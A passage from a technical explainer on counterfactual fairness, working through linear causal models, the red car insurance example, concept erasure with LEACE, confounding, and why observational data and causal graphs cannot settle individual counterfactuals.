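$$t = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A person with A = 0, U₁ = 1 and U₂ = 3 has X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 3.5. Setting A to 1 gives her X₁ = 3 and X₂ = 1 + 1.5 + 3 = 5.5, so both features rise by 2. The table compares three predictors on her actual record, her true counterfactual, and an attribute flip.

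| Predictor | w·t + c | Actual record | Counterfactual | Attribute flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ + X₂ | 4 | 4.5 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| X₁ − X₂ | 0 | −2.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| X₁ + X₂ − 4A | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Flipping A while holding X fixed measures c(a′ − a) but misses the rest of the counterfactual gap, w·t(a′ − a). The flip test therefore checks only whether the predictor gives A its own weight. It passes X₁ + X₂, although the counterfactual gap is 4, and fails X₁ + X₂ − 4A, which has no gap. It finds the right gap when w·t is zero, as it is for X₁ − X₂.

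If we hold the features fixed, we pair people whose background variables differ, as we do when we match students on their scores. De Lara and colleagues give the example of Bob, a man who is 190 cm tall and weighs 80 kg. An attribute flip would make him a woman of the same height and weight. Their own method, which maps the measurements of 247 men onto those of 260 women, gives him a counterpart who is 177 cm tall and weighs 59 kg.

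The predictor X₁ − X₂ is fair without using A, because A's effects on X₁ and X₂ are equal and cancel. A small change in a coefficient can make it unfair. If the effect of X₁ on X₂ were 0.6 instead of 0.5, t would be (2, 2.2) and the gap would be −0.2.

### Predictors that are not linear

Decision trees and neural networks are not linear in their inputs. As long as the causal model is linear, the counterfactual features are still x + t(a′ − a), so a predictor f is fair exactly when

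$$f(x + t(a'-a),\, a') = f(x, a)$$

for all values a and a′ and practically every x. De Lara and colleagues prove a more general version for causal models in which a person's record determines the background variables. The map from x to the counterfactual features can then be any function the model implies, not just a shift.

When the counterfactual is a shift, setting a′ to 0 in the fairness condition gives f(x, a) = f(x − ta, 0). A predictor is therefore fair exactly when it depends only on the corrected features x − ta. A researcher who knows t can correct the features once and then train any kind of model on them. Auditing a finished non-linear model takes more work, because its gap can differ from person to person and the researcher has to examine it over the whole range of x.

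### What the result needs

The shift is the same for everyone only if A does not interact with anything else. In one of De Lara and colleagues' examples, X₁ = U₁ and X₂ = AX₁² + U₂, so A interacts with X₁. Changing A from 0 to 1 raises X₂ by 1 for a person with X₁ = 1 and by 9 for a person with X₁ = 3, so no constant correction works for both. The corrected feature X₂ − AX₁² would be fair, but the researcher must know the form of the interaction to construct it.

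The noise must also be additive, and A must not affect it. Generali Lince and colleagues simulated a reversal in which the attribute multiplies the background variable instead. If X = V in one group and −V in the other, the predictor X has a gap of 2|V|, which differs from person to person.

Real scores often violate linearity because they have a maximum. De Lara and colleagues fitted a linear model to the records of Black and white American law students and shifted each student by the estimated effect of race. Some of the resulting counterfactual students had grade averages above 4.0, the highest possible. A student with a 3.9 cannot gain 0.3, so a constant shift is at best an approximation near the top of the scale. Such impossible values are a useful warning, but their absence proves little, because no set of records can confirm that the effect is the same for everyone.

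Finally, the coefficients must be known. The researcher sets them in a simulation, but a fairness method has to estimate them. It needs only the total effects t, not the separate direct effects in B and d. De Lara and colleagues note that if the model is known to be linear and A is unrelated to the noise, the difference between the groups' average features estimates t, even if the causal graph is unknown. If A and a feature share a cause, Cai and Kuroki describe two ways to recover the total effect. The back-door method regresses the feature on A and on recorded variables that A does not affect and that block every path through a common cause. The coefficient of A is then the total effect. The other method uses an instrument, a variable that is related to A but is connected to the feature only through A. Dividing the instrument's covariance with the feature by its covariance with A gives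 the total effect.

A method that estimates t as t̂ and sets c = −w·t̂ has a gap of w·(t − t̂)(a′ − a). Each feature's error in t̂ contributes to the gap in proportion to the predictor's weight on that feature, and these contributions can cancel or add up.

### The red car

The condition w·t + c = 0 does not mention the outcome Y. The weights of a trained predictor, however, depend on how Y arises, so the same method can be fair in one world and unfair in another. Kusner and colleagues show this with a story about car insurance. Aggressive drivers (U) tend to choose red cars (X) and have more accidents (Y). Members of one racial group (A) also tend to choose red cars, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. In linear form,

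$$X = \alpha A + \beta U, \qquad Y = \gamma U,$$

with A and U uncorrelated. Let α = 2, β = 1 and γ = 3, let A have variance 0.25 (a fair coin toss), and let U have variance 1.

An insurer that ignores race and regresses accidents on car colour alone finds the slope

$$\lambda = \frac{\text{Cov}(X,Y)}{\text{Var}(X)} = \frac{\beta\gamma\,\text{Var}(U)}{\alpha^2\,\text{Var}(A) + \beta^2\,\text{Var}(U)} = \frac{3}{1 + 1} = 1.5.$$

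The predictor is 1.5X and A shifts X by 2, so the gap is 3. The insurer charges members of the group for a taste in cars that, in their case, is unrelated to their driving.

If the insurer regresses accidents on both X and A, the least-squares fit is exact, because U = (X − αA)/β and therefore Y = (γ/β)(X − αA). The predictor is 3X − 6A = 3U, and its gap is 3 × 2 − 6 = 0. The regression would be unfair if it left out race (A). Kusner and colleagues prove that including race makes it fair for any non-zero coefficients.

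They add that in this model any non-constant predictor that uses only X must be unfair, since changing A always changes X. That is true of linear predictors, but some non-linear predictors give the same output for different values of X. For example, if A is binary and α = 2, the function sin(πX) gives the same output for both members of every counterfactual pair because it repeats every two units, though it would not be a realistic way to price insurance.

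Two small changes to the story reverse the verdict on the second regression. In the first variant, X also affects Y, with coefficient θ. Kusner and colleagues' example is policing: race affects where people live (X), and neighbourhoods with more police record more arrests (Y), whatever the residents do. In the second variant, A affects Y directly, with coefficient η, as when discrimination affects graduates' careers. Regression on X and A still reproduces Y exactly, so its predictions are

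$$(\gamma + \theta\beta)U + \alpha\theta a \qquad \text{and} \qquad \gamma U + \eta a.$$

The gaps are αθ and η, the total effects of A on Y itself. The regression predicts Y accurately, including the part caused by A. The table uses θ = 1 and η = 1 and adds a third method, which regresses Y on the corrected feature X − 2A.

| Equation for Y | Regression on X | Gap | Regression on X and A | Gap | Regression on X − 2A | Gap |
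|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3U | 1.5X | 3 | 3X − 6A | 0 | 3(X − 2A) | 0 |
| 3U + X | 2.5X | 5 | 4X − 6A | 2 | 4(X − 2A) | 0 |
| 3U + A | 1.75X | 3.5 | 3X − 5A | 1 | 3(X − 2A) | 0 |

(The supplement to Kusner and colleagues' paper prints different coefficients on U for the two variants. With the numbers used here they would be 2 and 2.5 instead of 4 and 3. They cannot be right, because the fit would then not reproduce Y. The terms in a are correct, and so is the conclusion that both predictors are unfair.)

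The distribution of X and A and the counterfactual pairs of features are identical in all three rows. The result for regression with X and A changes only because the equation for Y changes, so a study that reports that this method passed needs to state whether A could affect the outcome in its reference model. The student model belongs to the first variant, which is why its most accurate predictor had a gap of ten marks. Correcting the features works in every row if the correction uses the true α.

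### When ordinary records are enough

So far the researcher has needed t. If A is uncorrelated with the background variables, she can do without it. Substituting X = tA + R into the linear predictor and taking the covariance with A gives

$$\text{Cov}(\hat{Y}, A) = (w \cdot t + c)\,\text{Var}(A) + w \cdot \text{Cov}(R, A).$$

R is a weighted sum of the background variables, so the last term is zero. Since A varies, the covariance is zero exactly when w·t + c = 0. So a linear predictor is counterfactually fair if and only if its predictions are uncorrelated with A. Anyone with the predictions and the group labels can check this.

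When A is binary, the test compares the two groups' average predictions. The difference between them equals w·t + c, which is the counterfactual gap for every individual. In the two-feature example, with 1,000 people in each group and independent noise of variance 1, the estimated gap for X₁ + X₂ would typically be off by about 0.08, so a true gap of 4 would be easy to detect.

If the noise is independent of A, not merely uncorrelated with it, a linear predictor that passes the test is a function of R alone, so its distribution is the same in every group. Demographic parity and counterfactual fairness then coincide for linear predictors. Rosenblatt and Witter claimed that the two nearly coincide in general, but De Lara and colleagues note that parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness for other predictors. The predictor that increases with preparation in one group and decreases with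 it in the other is uncorrelated with A but unfair. The test does not detect this because the predictor, written in terms of the records, contains the product of A and X, which a linear predictor cannot contain.

*Counterfactual Fairness Through Transforming Data Orthogonal to Bias* (Chen and Zhu, 2024) turns the covariance condition into a method. Chen and Zhu make the smallest change to the recorded features that leaves every feature uncorrelated with every protected attribute, and then train any model on the result. The method handles several protected attributes at once and continuous ones such as age or income. Their theorem assumes that the features and protected attributes are jointly normal and that each has its own independent noise. Uncorrelated variables are then independent, and Chen and Zhu conclude that a predictor using the features is counterfactually fair.

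The last step needs the equation for X to be linear, which the theorem does not state. Suppose A is normal and X = U when A is positive but −U when A is negative, with U normal around zero and independent of A. X is then independent of A, and the two are jointly normal, so the theorem's assumptions hold. But changing the sign of a person's A reverses the sign of their X. Independence in the records therefore does not show that A is missing from the equation for X. It does if the equation is linear, because zero covariance then forces the coefficient on A to be zero.

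The method does not require normality, however. A variable coded 0 or 1 cannot be jointly normal with other variables, so the theorem does not cover sex or race in their usual coding, but the covariance argument above does. Chen and Zhu report promising results with categorical attributes too, as expected from that argument if the features respond roughly linearly to the attribute.

### Erasing an attribute from the features

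A technique from research on language models does the same job. Concept erasure edits a vector of features, usually a model's internal representation of a text, so that a classifier can no longer detect a concept such as gender in it. *LEACE* (2023), short for least-squares concept erasure, gives a formula that defeats every linear classifier and changes the features as little as possible on average. The paper proves that a linear edit r(x) = Px + b achieves this exactly when

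$$P\,\Sigma_{XA} = 0,$$

where Σ_XA is the vector of covariances between the features and A. For group labels, this is the same as making every group's average feature vector equal.

This condition concerns correlation and says nothing about causes. Under the linear causal model with uncorrelated noise, however, Σ_XA = t Var(A), so the condition becomes Pt = 0. It follows that

$$r(x + t(a'-a)) = Px + Pt(a'-a) + b = r(x).$$

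Both members of every counterfactual pair have the same features after erasure, so the edit has removed the whole effect of A from each person's record. Any predictor, linear or nonlinear, that uses only the edited record is therefore counterfactually fair.

Many matrices satisfy Pt = 0. LEACE uses the one that alters the features least. With a single protected attribute and Σ for the covariance matrix of the features, its formula simplifies to

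$$P = I - \frac{t\,t^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}}{t^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}t}.$$

In the two-feature example, with A a fair coin toss and the noise again independent with variance 1, this works out as

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & -0.4 \\ -0.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

After erasure, the two features equal 0.4(X₁ − X₂) and −0.6(X₁ − X₂), up to additive constants. Both are multiples of X₁ − X₂, the only combination of the two features that was already fair.

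An edit that does not use A must remove one dimension of the features entirely. If there is only one feature and A affects it, only a constant remains. In the student model, applying LEACE to the test score would make the school predict 65 for everybody, with an error of 11.2 marks, when a fair predictor can achieve an error of 5. Including A in the vector before erasing it avoids this loss. The covariances with A are then proportional to (t, 1), and the formula returns the corrected features X − tA, up to a constant, with A itself reduced to a constant. In the student model, the corrected feature is X + 10A, which contains all the information about preparation in the record.

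When LEACE erases gender as a fairness correction, it only needs to map the two members of a counterfactual pair to the same point, so gender does not need a value that means "absent". *LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark that uses structural counterfactuals to judge explanations of language models, restricts LEACE to a dataset about disease symptoms. It calls erasing gender "ill-defined" because gender changes from one value to another, whereas a symptom can be absent. This matters for the benchmark because it measures a concept's effect by comparing predictions before and after erasure, and the prediction for an erased record is not the prediction for the same person with another gender.

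*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) extends the connection beyond linear edits. It gives each group an invertible map from the group's features to a distribution that all groups share. Applying the map for a record's own group and then the inverse of another group's map produces a counterfactual. In the linear model, the map for group a is x − ta, so the counterfactual is again the shift x + t(a′ − a). Saillenfest stresses that infinitely many sets of maps make the distributions match, and that they pair people up differently. The method narrows the choice by favouring counterfactuals that lie mainly along the line between the groups' averages. A linear causal model with uncorrelated noise supports this preference because the line between the averages then has the direction of t.

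When the causal model is not linear, erasure can fail to remove any of the effect. In the reversal example, switching groups reverses the sign of every person's feature. But if V averages zero, the groups already have equal means, so LEACE changes nothing.

### When the attribute is correlated with the noise

The covariance test, Chen and Zhu's method and erasure all depend on A being uncorrelated with the background variables. Suppose X = 2A + U, A has variance 0.25, and the covariance of A and U is 0.125. U is then 0.125/0.25 = 0.5 higher on average in group 1 than in group 0, perhaps because the region where people grew up influences both A and U. The groups' average values of X differ by 2.5, but A causes only 2 of that difference.

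| Predictor | Difference between group averages | Counterfactual gap |
|---|---|---|
| X | 2.5 | 2 |
| X − 2.5A | 0 | −0.5 |
| X − 2A | 0.5 | 0 |

Removing the correlation produces X − 2.5A. It passes the covariance test perfectly, but it overcorrects, and everyone's prediction would be 0.5 lower in group 1 than in group 0. The fair predictor X − 2A equals U and fails the test. More data would not help, because the test estimates the middle column with ever greater precision and the last column is a different quantity. In general, a linear predictor with zero covariance has

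$$w \cdot t + c = -\frac{w \cdot \text{Cov}(R, A)}{\text{Var}(A)}.$$

Erasure fails in the same way because it removes the direction of Σ_XA, which may no longer be the direction of t. If U₁ in the two-feature example has a covariance of 0.125 with A and U₂ has none, the covariances of the features with A are 0.625 and 0.5625. Erasure then leaves the combination 0.9X₁ − X₂ instead of X₁ − X₂, which has a gap of −0.2.

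The red car regression is less vulnerable to a correlation between aggressive driving, U, and group membership, A. If aggressive driving were more common in one group, regressing Y = 3U on X and A would still recover 3X − 6A, because X and A together determine U exactly. The predictions would be counterfactually fair but correlated with A, so an auditor who relied on the covariance test would reject them.

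De Lara and colleagues regard the condition as met in almost all fairness problems, because attributes such as race, sex and age typically have no observable causes. They also assume that A and the features have no hidden common cause, which a lack of recorded causes does not rule out. If a common cause is recorded, the back-door method can recover the true t. If it is not, a predictor trained on inferred background variables may no longer be fair, according to *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (2019). The researcher then has to ask how strong the hidden cause would need to be to matter.

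Selection can create the same correlation even when A is assigned by coin toss. Suppose the law school keeps records only of the students it admits, again with a cut-off score of 65, which demands a higher U from students in group 1. Among admitted students, the average U is about 1.53 in group 1 and 0.29 in group 0, so the groups' average scores differ by 3.8 points instead of 10. If a method learned its correction from these records and gave the score the same weight as the fair predictor does, it would use 2X + 7.6A. Its average prediction would be the same for admitted students in both groups, but being in group 1 would still lower every student's prediction by about 12 marks.

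## Why are data and a causal graph not enough to settle the question?

Observational data can show whether a linear predictor is counterfactually fair if the causal model is linear and the protected attribute A is uncorrelated with the background variables. If the model isn't linear, a researcher may be unable to tell a fair predictor from an unfair one, even with the causal graph, unlimited data and experiments that set A for everyone.

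### One set of records, opposite verdicts

Let A be 0 or 1, let U follow a standard normal distribution independent of A, and compare two equations for a feature X:

$$X = tA + U \qquad \text{and} \qquad X = tA + (1-2A)U.$$

Both equations have the graph A → X ← U, and they are identical in group 0. In group 1, the second equation reverses the sign of U, so a background that raises X in one group lowers it in the other. Because U's normal distribution is symmetric around zero, −U has the same distribution as U. X is therefore normal with mean tA and variance 1 under both equations, whether people belong to their groups naturally or an experimenter assigns them.

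The predictor X − tA returns U in the first model, so its counterfactual gap is zero. In the second model, it returns U when A = 0 and −U when A = 1, so the gap is 2|U|, which averages about 1.6.

Suppose the law school has only records of group membership and entrance scores. The equations X = 70 − 10A + 5U and X = 70 − 10A + 5(1 − 2A)U fit the scores equally well. The table gives the mean absolute gap, in marks, of two predictors the school could compute from those records.

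| Predictor | U raises scores in both groups | U raises scores in group 0 and lowers them in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2X + 20A − 75 | 0 | 16 |
| 2X − 75 in group 0, 185 − 2X in group 1 | 16 | 0 |

The second predictor rewards low scores in group 1, and hardly anyone would defend it. But the objection to it assumes that better preparation raises scores in both groups. That assumption is reasonable, but it comes from knowledge of schools, not from the graph or the scores.

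Symmetry simplifies the example but isn't essential. With any continuous distribution, an equation can reverse the order in one group, so that the background that puts someone at the 90th percentile of group 0 would put the same person at the 10th percentile of group 1. Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, use noise U spread evenly between 0 and 1. In one group the outcome equals U. In the other it equals either U − 1 or −U, and both versions spread the outcomes evenly between −1 and 0. For a person in that other group with an outcome of −0.9, the first version gives a counterfactual of 0.1 and the second gives 0.9. They are criticising the practice of training neural networks to reproduce the distribution of the records and then using them to compute counterfactuals. Both versions reproduce the records perfectly, so improving the fit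 cannot show which one is correct.

There are also models between these extremes. Keep X = U in group 0, and in group 1 let

$$X = t + \rho U + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,W,$$

where W is a second standard normal background variable, independent of U and A. Every ρ from −1 to 1 gives the same distribution of X in both groups. The mean absolute gap of X − tA is

$$2\sqrt{(1-\rho)/\pi},$$

which runs from 0 at ρ = 1, through 1.13 at ρ = 0, to 1.6 at ρ = −1.

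### Counting people who change

The same freedom exists when features take only two values, and there we can analyse it by counting. Suppose X records whether an applicant passes a credit check, 30% pass in group 0 and 70% in group 1, and A is independent of the background variables. Fawkes and Evans analyse such cases by sorting people according to what X would be under each value of A. Since X and A each take two values, there are only four possibilities.

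| X under A = 0 | X under A = 1 | Share if as few people as possible change | Share if everyone changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| fail | fail | 30% | 0% |
| pass | pass | 30% | 0% |
| fail | pass | 40% | 70% |
| pass | fail | 0% | 30% |

Both columns of shares match the records, because in each, 30% of people pass under A = 0 and 70% pass under A = 1. If a fraction q of people would pass only under A = 0, then 40% + q must pass only under A = 1, so the result depends on A for 40% + 2q of people. Since q can be anything from 0 to 30%, that share can be anything from 40% to 100%. An experiment that assigned A at random would measure the same 30% and 70%, so it would not determine q.

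If a bank approves everyone who passes, these records prove that its rule is unfair, because at least 40% of applicants would get a different answer in the other group, but they don't show whether anyone in group 1 would have done better in group 0. When the pass rates are equal, the records no longer prove even that the rule is unfair. If half of each group passes, the share of applicants who would get a different answer in the other group can be anything from none to all. The bank that sorts applicants by birth date would leave the same records as a bank that ignores A, as long as nobody writes down the dates.

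### The causal hierarchy theorem

These examples fit a three-layer hierarchy of causal questions described by Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who developed much of the theory of SCMs. Observation is at the bottom, intervention is above it and counterfactuals are at the top.

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that for almost every SCM, even complete knowledge of one layer leaves some question in the layers above it open (the causal hierarchy theorem). Some other model matches the true one on everything in the lower layer but differs from it on something higher up. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has probability zero of being an exception. One exception is a model in which X is a coin toss and Y copies X, where experiments determine every counterfactual.

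In one of their examples, two models give the same trial results but different counterfactuals. A coin toss decides who gets a treatment, and a second coin, U₂, affects whether a patient recovers or dies. In the first model, patients recover only when U₂ = 1, whether or not they are treated. In the second, treated patients recover only when U₂ = 1, and untreated patients recover only when U₂ = 0. Under both models, a randomised trial finds 50% recovery in each arm. Now consider a patient who took the treatment and died, which means U₂ = 0. Without the treatment, she would still have died under the first model but would have recovered under the second.

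The case against relying on a causal graph comes from examples like the reversed test scores, where the two models have the same graph but disagree by a large amount. The theorem alone does not show that a graph is insufficient, because the rival models can have different graphs. In the medical example, treatment has an arrow to recovery only in the second model. The theorem also does not establish how large the disagreement must be. Its proof alters a model by changing people's responses with a small probability, and in one worked case the two models differ by half a percentage point on the chance that a patient would survive whether or not they had high blood pressure.

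Bareinboim and colleagues take the theorem to mean that causal inference needs assumptions from outside the data, not that it is impossible. As *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) points out, researchers usually assume that the true model belongs to some smaller class. Sometimes they can justify the class from what they know about the subject. In other cases they argue only that the excluded models are a negligible part of all possible models, which is weaker support because the true model is not drawn at random from the possible ones.

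### Equations that give a unique answer

Linearity is more than a researcher needs. Suppose the noise is additive, so that

$$X_2 = g(A, X_1) + U_2,$$

where g can have any shape and U₂ is independent of A and X₁. Averaging X₂ among people who share the same A and X₁ gives g, up to a constant that does not matter. Subtracting g from a person's X₂ gives U₂, and the counterfactual follows. This covers the interaction model X₂ = AX₁² + U₂, for which no single shift worked for everyone. The effect of A differs from person to person, but the records determine each person's effect.

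Data can provide evidence against additive noise. If X = g(A) + U, the two groups' distributions must have the same shape, though one may be shifted. Test scores with a standard deviation of 5 in group 0 and 8 in group 1 would refute this model. Equal shapes would not confirm it, because the reversed model also produces them.

A weaker assumption also gives a unique answer. Let X = f(A, U), with one noise variable that is independent of A, and let f increase strictly with U in both groups. Write $F_a(x)$ for the share of group a with a value of x or less. Someone's rank in her group then equals her rank in U, and changing A leaves U alone, so she keeps her rank:

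$$x' = F_{a'}^{-1}\big(F_a(x)\big).$$

Suppose scores are normally distributed, with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 5 in group 0, and an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 8 in group 1. A student in group 1 who scored 68 is one standard deviation above her group's average. If she kept the same rank in group 0, she would have scored 75. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (2025) treats keeping one's rank as the condition that makes counterfactuals consistent and extends it to features with several dimensions. It adds that whether the condition is appropriate depends on the context.

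Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah (2023), in *Counterfactual Identifiability of Bijective Causal Models*, study equations in which, once the direct causes are fixed, each value of the feature comes from exactly one value of the noise. Additive noise is a special case. They show that two such equations give the same counterfactuals exactly when one's noise variable is a relabelling of the other's and the relabelling does not depend on the direct causes. The reversed model fails this condition because it relabels U as −U in one group only. Being able to recover the noise is therefore not enough to determine the counterfactuals, and their theorems add further conditions.

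| Situation | Condition on the noise | Condition on the equation | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hidden common cause | independent of the direct causes | strictly monotone in the noise, in the same direction for all values of the causes | none |
| Hidden common cause, with an instrument | independent of the instrument | strictly monotone and twice differentiable in the noise | the instrument has at least as many values as the causes and influences them strongly; every noise value can occur with every value of the causes |
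| Hidden common cause, with recorded back-door variables | independent of the causes once these variables are known | invertible, and smooth in the causes | the recorded variables influence the noise strongly |

As printed, the first theorem could be read as allowing the direction to differ between values of the causes, but the U − 1 and −U example in the paper's appendix rules that out. The last row is the only one that covers features with several dimensions, but its proof differentiates with respect to the causes, which is impossible for an attribute coded 0 or 1. The instrument theorem does allow such attributes, but it is hard to use in practice because a researcher would need a recorded variable that influences race or sex and is otherwise unconnected to the feature.

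### What a fitted network assumes

A normalizing flow is a neural network that converts data into noise and can run in reverse. Javaloy, Sánchez-Martín and Valera (2023), in *Causal normalizing flows*, train one to recover a noise value for each variable in a causal model. They assume that the equations are invertible and differentiable in both directions, the graph has no cycles, the noise variables are independent, and the researcher knows at least the causal order of the variables. They rely on a theorem about models in which each variable increases with its own noise. If two such models produce the same distribution of records, their noise variables differ only by a separate relabelling of each one. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) reaches a similar result for whole models with monotone equations, given the causal order and independent noise.

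Much depends on the requirement that each equation increase in its noise term. Javaloy and colleagues show that any acyclic model can be rewritten in this form by replacing each equation with one that maps percentiles to values. The rewriting preserves the distribution of records but can change the counterfactuals. For example, it turns tA + (1 − 2A)U into tA + U, the rival model from the start of this section.

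For a continuous cause, smoothness rules out such a reversal, because the effect of U on X would have to pass through zero to change sign, and the equation would not be invertible there. This argument doesn't apply to a binary attribute, which has no values between 0 and 1. Javaloy and colleagues treat discrete variables as the whole-number part of continuous ones, which assumes that values in between exist.

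Their experiments also show that two models can fit the data equally well but differ in how accurately they predict counterfactuals. On a simulated model with nine variables, their flow and an older one called CAREFL each had a divergence of 1.51 from the true distribution of records. But the root mean squared error of the counterfactuals was 0.01 for their flow and 0.08 for CAREFL. Their flow had the causal graph built in, while CAREFL had only the order of the variables.

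Tan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Counterfactual identifiability beyond global monotonicity*, try to do without a fixed direction because, in robotics, the same small push can move an object either way depending on how the gripper touches it. Instead of monotonicity, they require that the relabelling between the true model and every other model that fits the data be the same for all values of the causes. That condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. For any equation with continuous noise, reversing the ranks for one value of the causes produces another model that fits the data but violates the condition. No equation with a varying cause can therefore satisfy it unless something else first excludes those models.

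In the paper's simulations with abrupt reversals, its method had a mean squared counterfactual error of 0.16, compared with about 0.73 for additive-noise and monotone methods. It also identified the direction correctly about 98% of the time. When the records look the same in either direction, as in the paper's counterexample, any such success must come from restrictions built into the method.

### When a record does not reveal the noise

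All of these results give each feature a single noise variable, or else demand extra information. Suppose the entrance score depends on preparation P and on luck L, both standard normal and independent of each other and of A:

$$X = 70 + 4P + 3L \ \text{ in group 0}, \qquad X = 60 + 3P + 4L \ \text{ in group 1}.$$

Preparation and luck raise the score in both groups, and the score's standard deviation is 5 in each, so the records match those of the original student model. But luck matters more in group 1, perhaps because fewer of its schools offer coaching for the test. The predictor 2X + 20A − 75 returns 65 + 8P + 6L under A = 0 and 65 + 6P + 8L under A = 1. The mean absolute gap between the two predictions is about 2.3 marks instead of zero.

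Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman prove that when an equation has several noise variables, data cannot in general determine the counterfactuals, even if the graph is known and there is no hidden common cause. They therefore propose estimating how wrong a fitted model's counterfactuals could be. Nasr-Esfahany, Alizadeh and Shah ran into this problem when they trained a flow with two-dimensional noise on points from ellipses. The average counterfactual error was about 600%, even though the noise was independent of its cause.

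Abduction still works in these cases, but it returns a distribution over the noise variables rather than a single value for each. The analyst starts from the model's distribution over these variables, discards every combination of values that contradicts the person's record, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one.

For the student in group 1 who scored 65, the model with luck gives a counterfactual score in group 0 with a mean of 74.8 and a standard deviation of 1.4. The original model's fair predictor gives her 75 on her actual record and a spread of values around 74.6 on her counterfactual record. Her actual prediction is a single number, so any spread in the counterfactual predictions violates the definition. Data on more students would not narrow the spread, because it arises from using a single score, which cannot separate a student's preparation from her luck.

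For yes-or-no features, abduction gives a probability. Suppose applicants in the credit check pass when U, spread evenly between 0 and 1, exceeds 0.7 in group 0 or 0.3 in group 1. An applicant in group 1 who passed must have U above 0.3. The probability that her U is also above 0.7, so that she would have passed in group 0, is 0.3/0.7, or 43%. In the model where everyone's result changes, that probability is zero. Bareinboim and colleagues calculate a similar figure for patients who went untreated and died. In their model, these patients make up 48.3% of the population, and those whom treatment would have saved make up 1.05% of the population. About 2% of these deaths were therefore avoidable, a figure that is exact only for that model.

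### Can group statistics stand in for the test?

Counterfactuals can be observed only in a simulation, but recorded data can be checked for patterns that counterfactual fairness implies. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) derive the pattern a predictor's outputs must show if changing A never changes them. They call this property counterfactual invariance, which is the same as counterfactual fairness when A is a protected attribute. The pattern depends on how the data arose.

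| How the data arose | What a counterfactually fair predictor must satisfy |
|---|---|
| The features cause the outcome; A and the outcome may share a hidden cause, but inclusion in the data does not depend on them | predictions independent of A (demographic parity) |
| The features cause the outcome; inclusion in the data may depend on A and the outcome, which share no hidden cause; given A, only features that A does not affect help to predict the outcome | predictions independent of A among people with the same outcome (equalized odds) |
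| The outcome causes the features | equalized odds |

When a model predicts how many readers will find a product review helpful, the features cause the outcome, because readers vote after seeing the text. Causation runs the other way when a model predicts a film reviewer's star rating from the review, because the reviewer's opinion shapes the text. The two independence conditions generally conflict, so an auditor must know the causal structure to choose the right statistic. If she chooses the wrong one, she may reject a fair predictor or discard useful information trying to repair it.

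Fawkes and Evans give a more general rule. If a set S of recorded variables is enough to calculate the effect of A on the predictions from observational data, a counterfactually fair predictor must be independent of A among people with the same S. For example, if region is the only common cause of group and preparation, the fair predictor 65 + 10U fails demographic parity overall but satisfies it within each region.

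A predictor that violates the relevant independence condition is unfair, but one that satisfies it may be unfair too. Fawkes and Evans prove that no set of independence conditions limits how many people's predictions would change had they belonged to another group, even for yes-or-no predictions. If a bank approves half of each group, infinitely many causal models fit its records, and in exactly one of them nobody's decision would change. More generally, for discrete variables, the models in which no prediction would change have measure zero among those that satisfy the independence conditions. This describes the space of models and doesn't give the probability that a particular bank is fair. For example, a bank that draws lots without looking at any file has a model in the measure-zero set and is therefore fair, but its approval rates can't show this because fairness depends on how it makes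 its decisions.

Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions constrain only distributions, while invariance concerns individual cases. They regard the conditions as about the closest substitute available from observational data. They use the conditions as penalties during training and report that this worked well on text.

In *Causal Fairness Analysis*, Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) separate a disparity into parts that arise through different causal mechanisms, such as a direct effect of sex on admission and an indirect effect through the choice of department. They prove that training a predictor to equalise group averages almost never removes every part. Their standard is stricter than counterfactual fairness in one respect, since counterfactual fairness allows effects along different paths to cancel.

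In some settings, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to a group fairness metric that can be checked from data. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, match it to demographic parity when the recorded outcome contains measurement error, to equalized odds when inclusion in the data depends on the outcome, and to calibration when inclusion depends on the predictors. Calibration requires people with the same prediction to have the same outcomes on average in every group. The causal graph alone cannot establish these equivalences, because the reversed test scores have the same graph as the ordinary ones, so each equivalence needs an assumption that excludes such models.

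Generali Lince and colleagues' simulations suggest another approach. Their counterfactuals hold only ability V fixed, so counterfactual fairness in their sense amounts to demographic parity among people with the same V. An auditor could check that from ordinary records if they included V, but would otherwise have to guess which people are equally able.

Monotone equations give a third setting. Suppose a feature has one noise variable U, independent of A, and the feature increases with U in both groups. If the prediction also increases with the feature in both groups, it is an increasing function of U for each value of A. Under demographic parity, the predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so the two functions must be identical, because a person at a given percentile of U gets the prediction at that percentile whichever value A takes. The counterfactual gap is therefore zero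 for everyone.

### The dispute over demographic parity

The monotone case helps show where Rosenblatt and Witter, who argue that counterfactual fairness is basically demographic parity, disagree with Silva, who denies it. Rosenblatt and Witter relabel a predictor's output as the background variable. In effect, they look at the predictor first and then choose, from all the models that fit the records, one in which it is fair. Both of the law school's predictors pass this way, including the one that rewards low scores in group 1, but no single model makes both fair.

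Silva replies that the causal model has to come first. In his counterexample, the predictor is fair only if the correlation ρ equals 1, and this is the same ρ that the records at the start of this section do not determine. Rosenblatt and Witter's conclusion therefore holds for that predictor if everyone would keep their rank, but Silva is right that we cannot infer this from parity.

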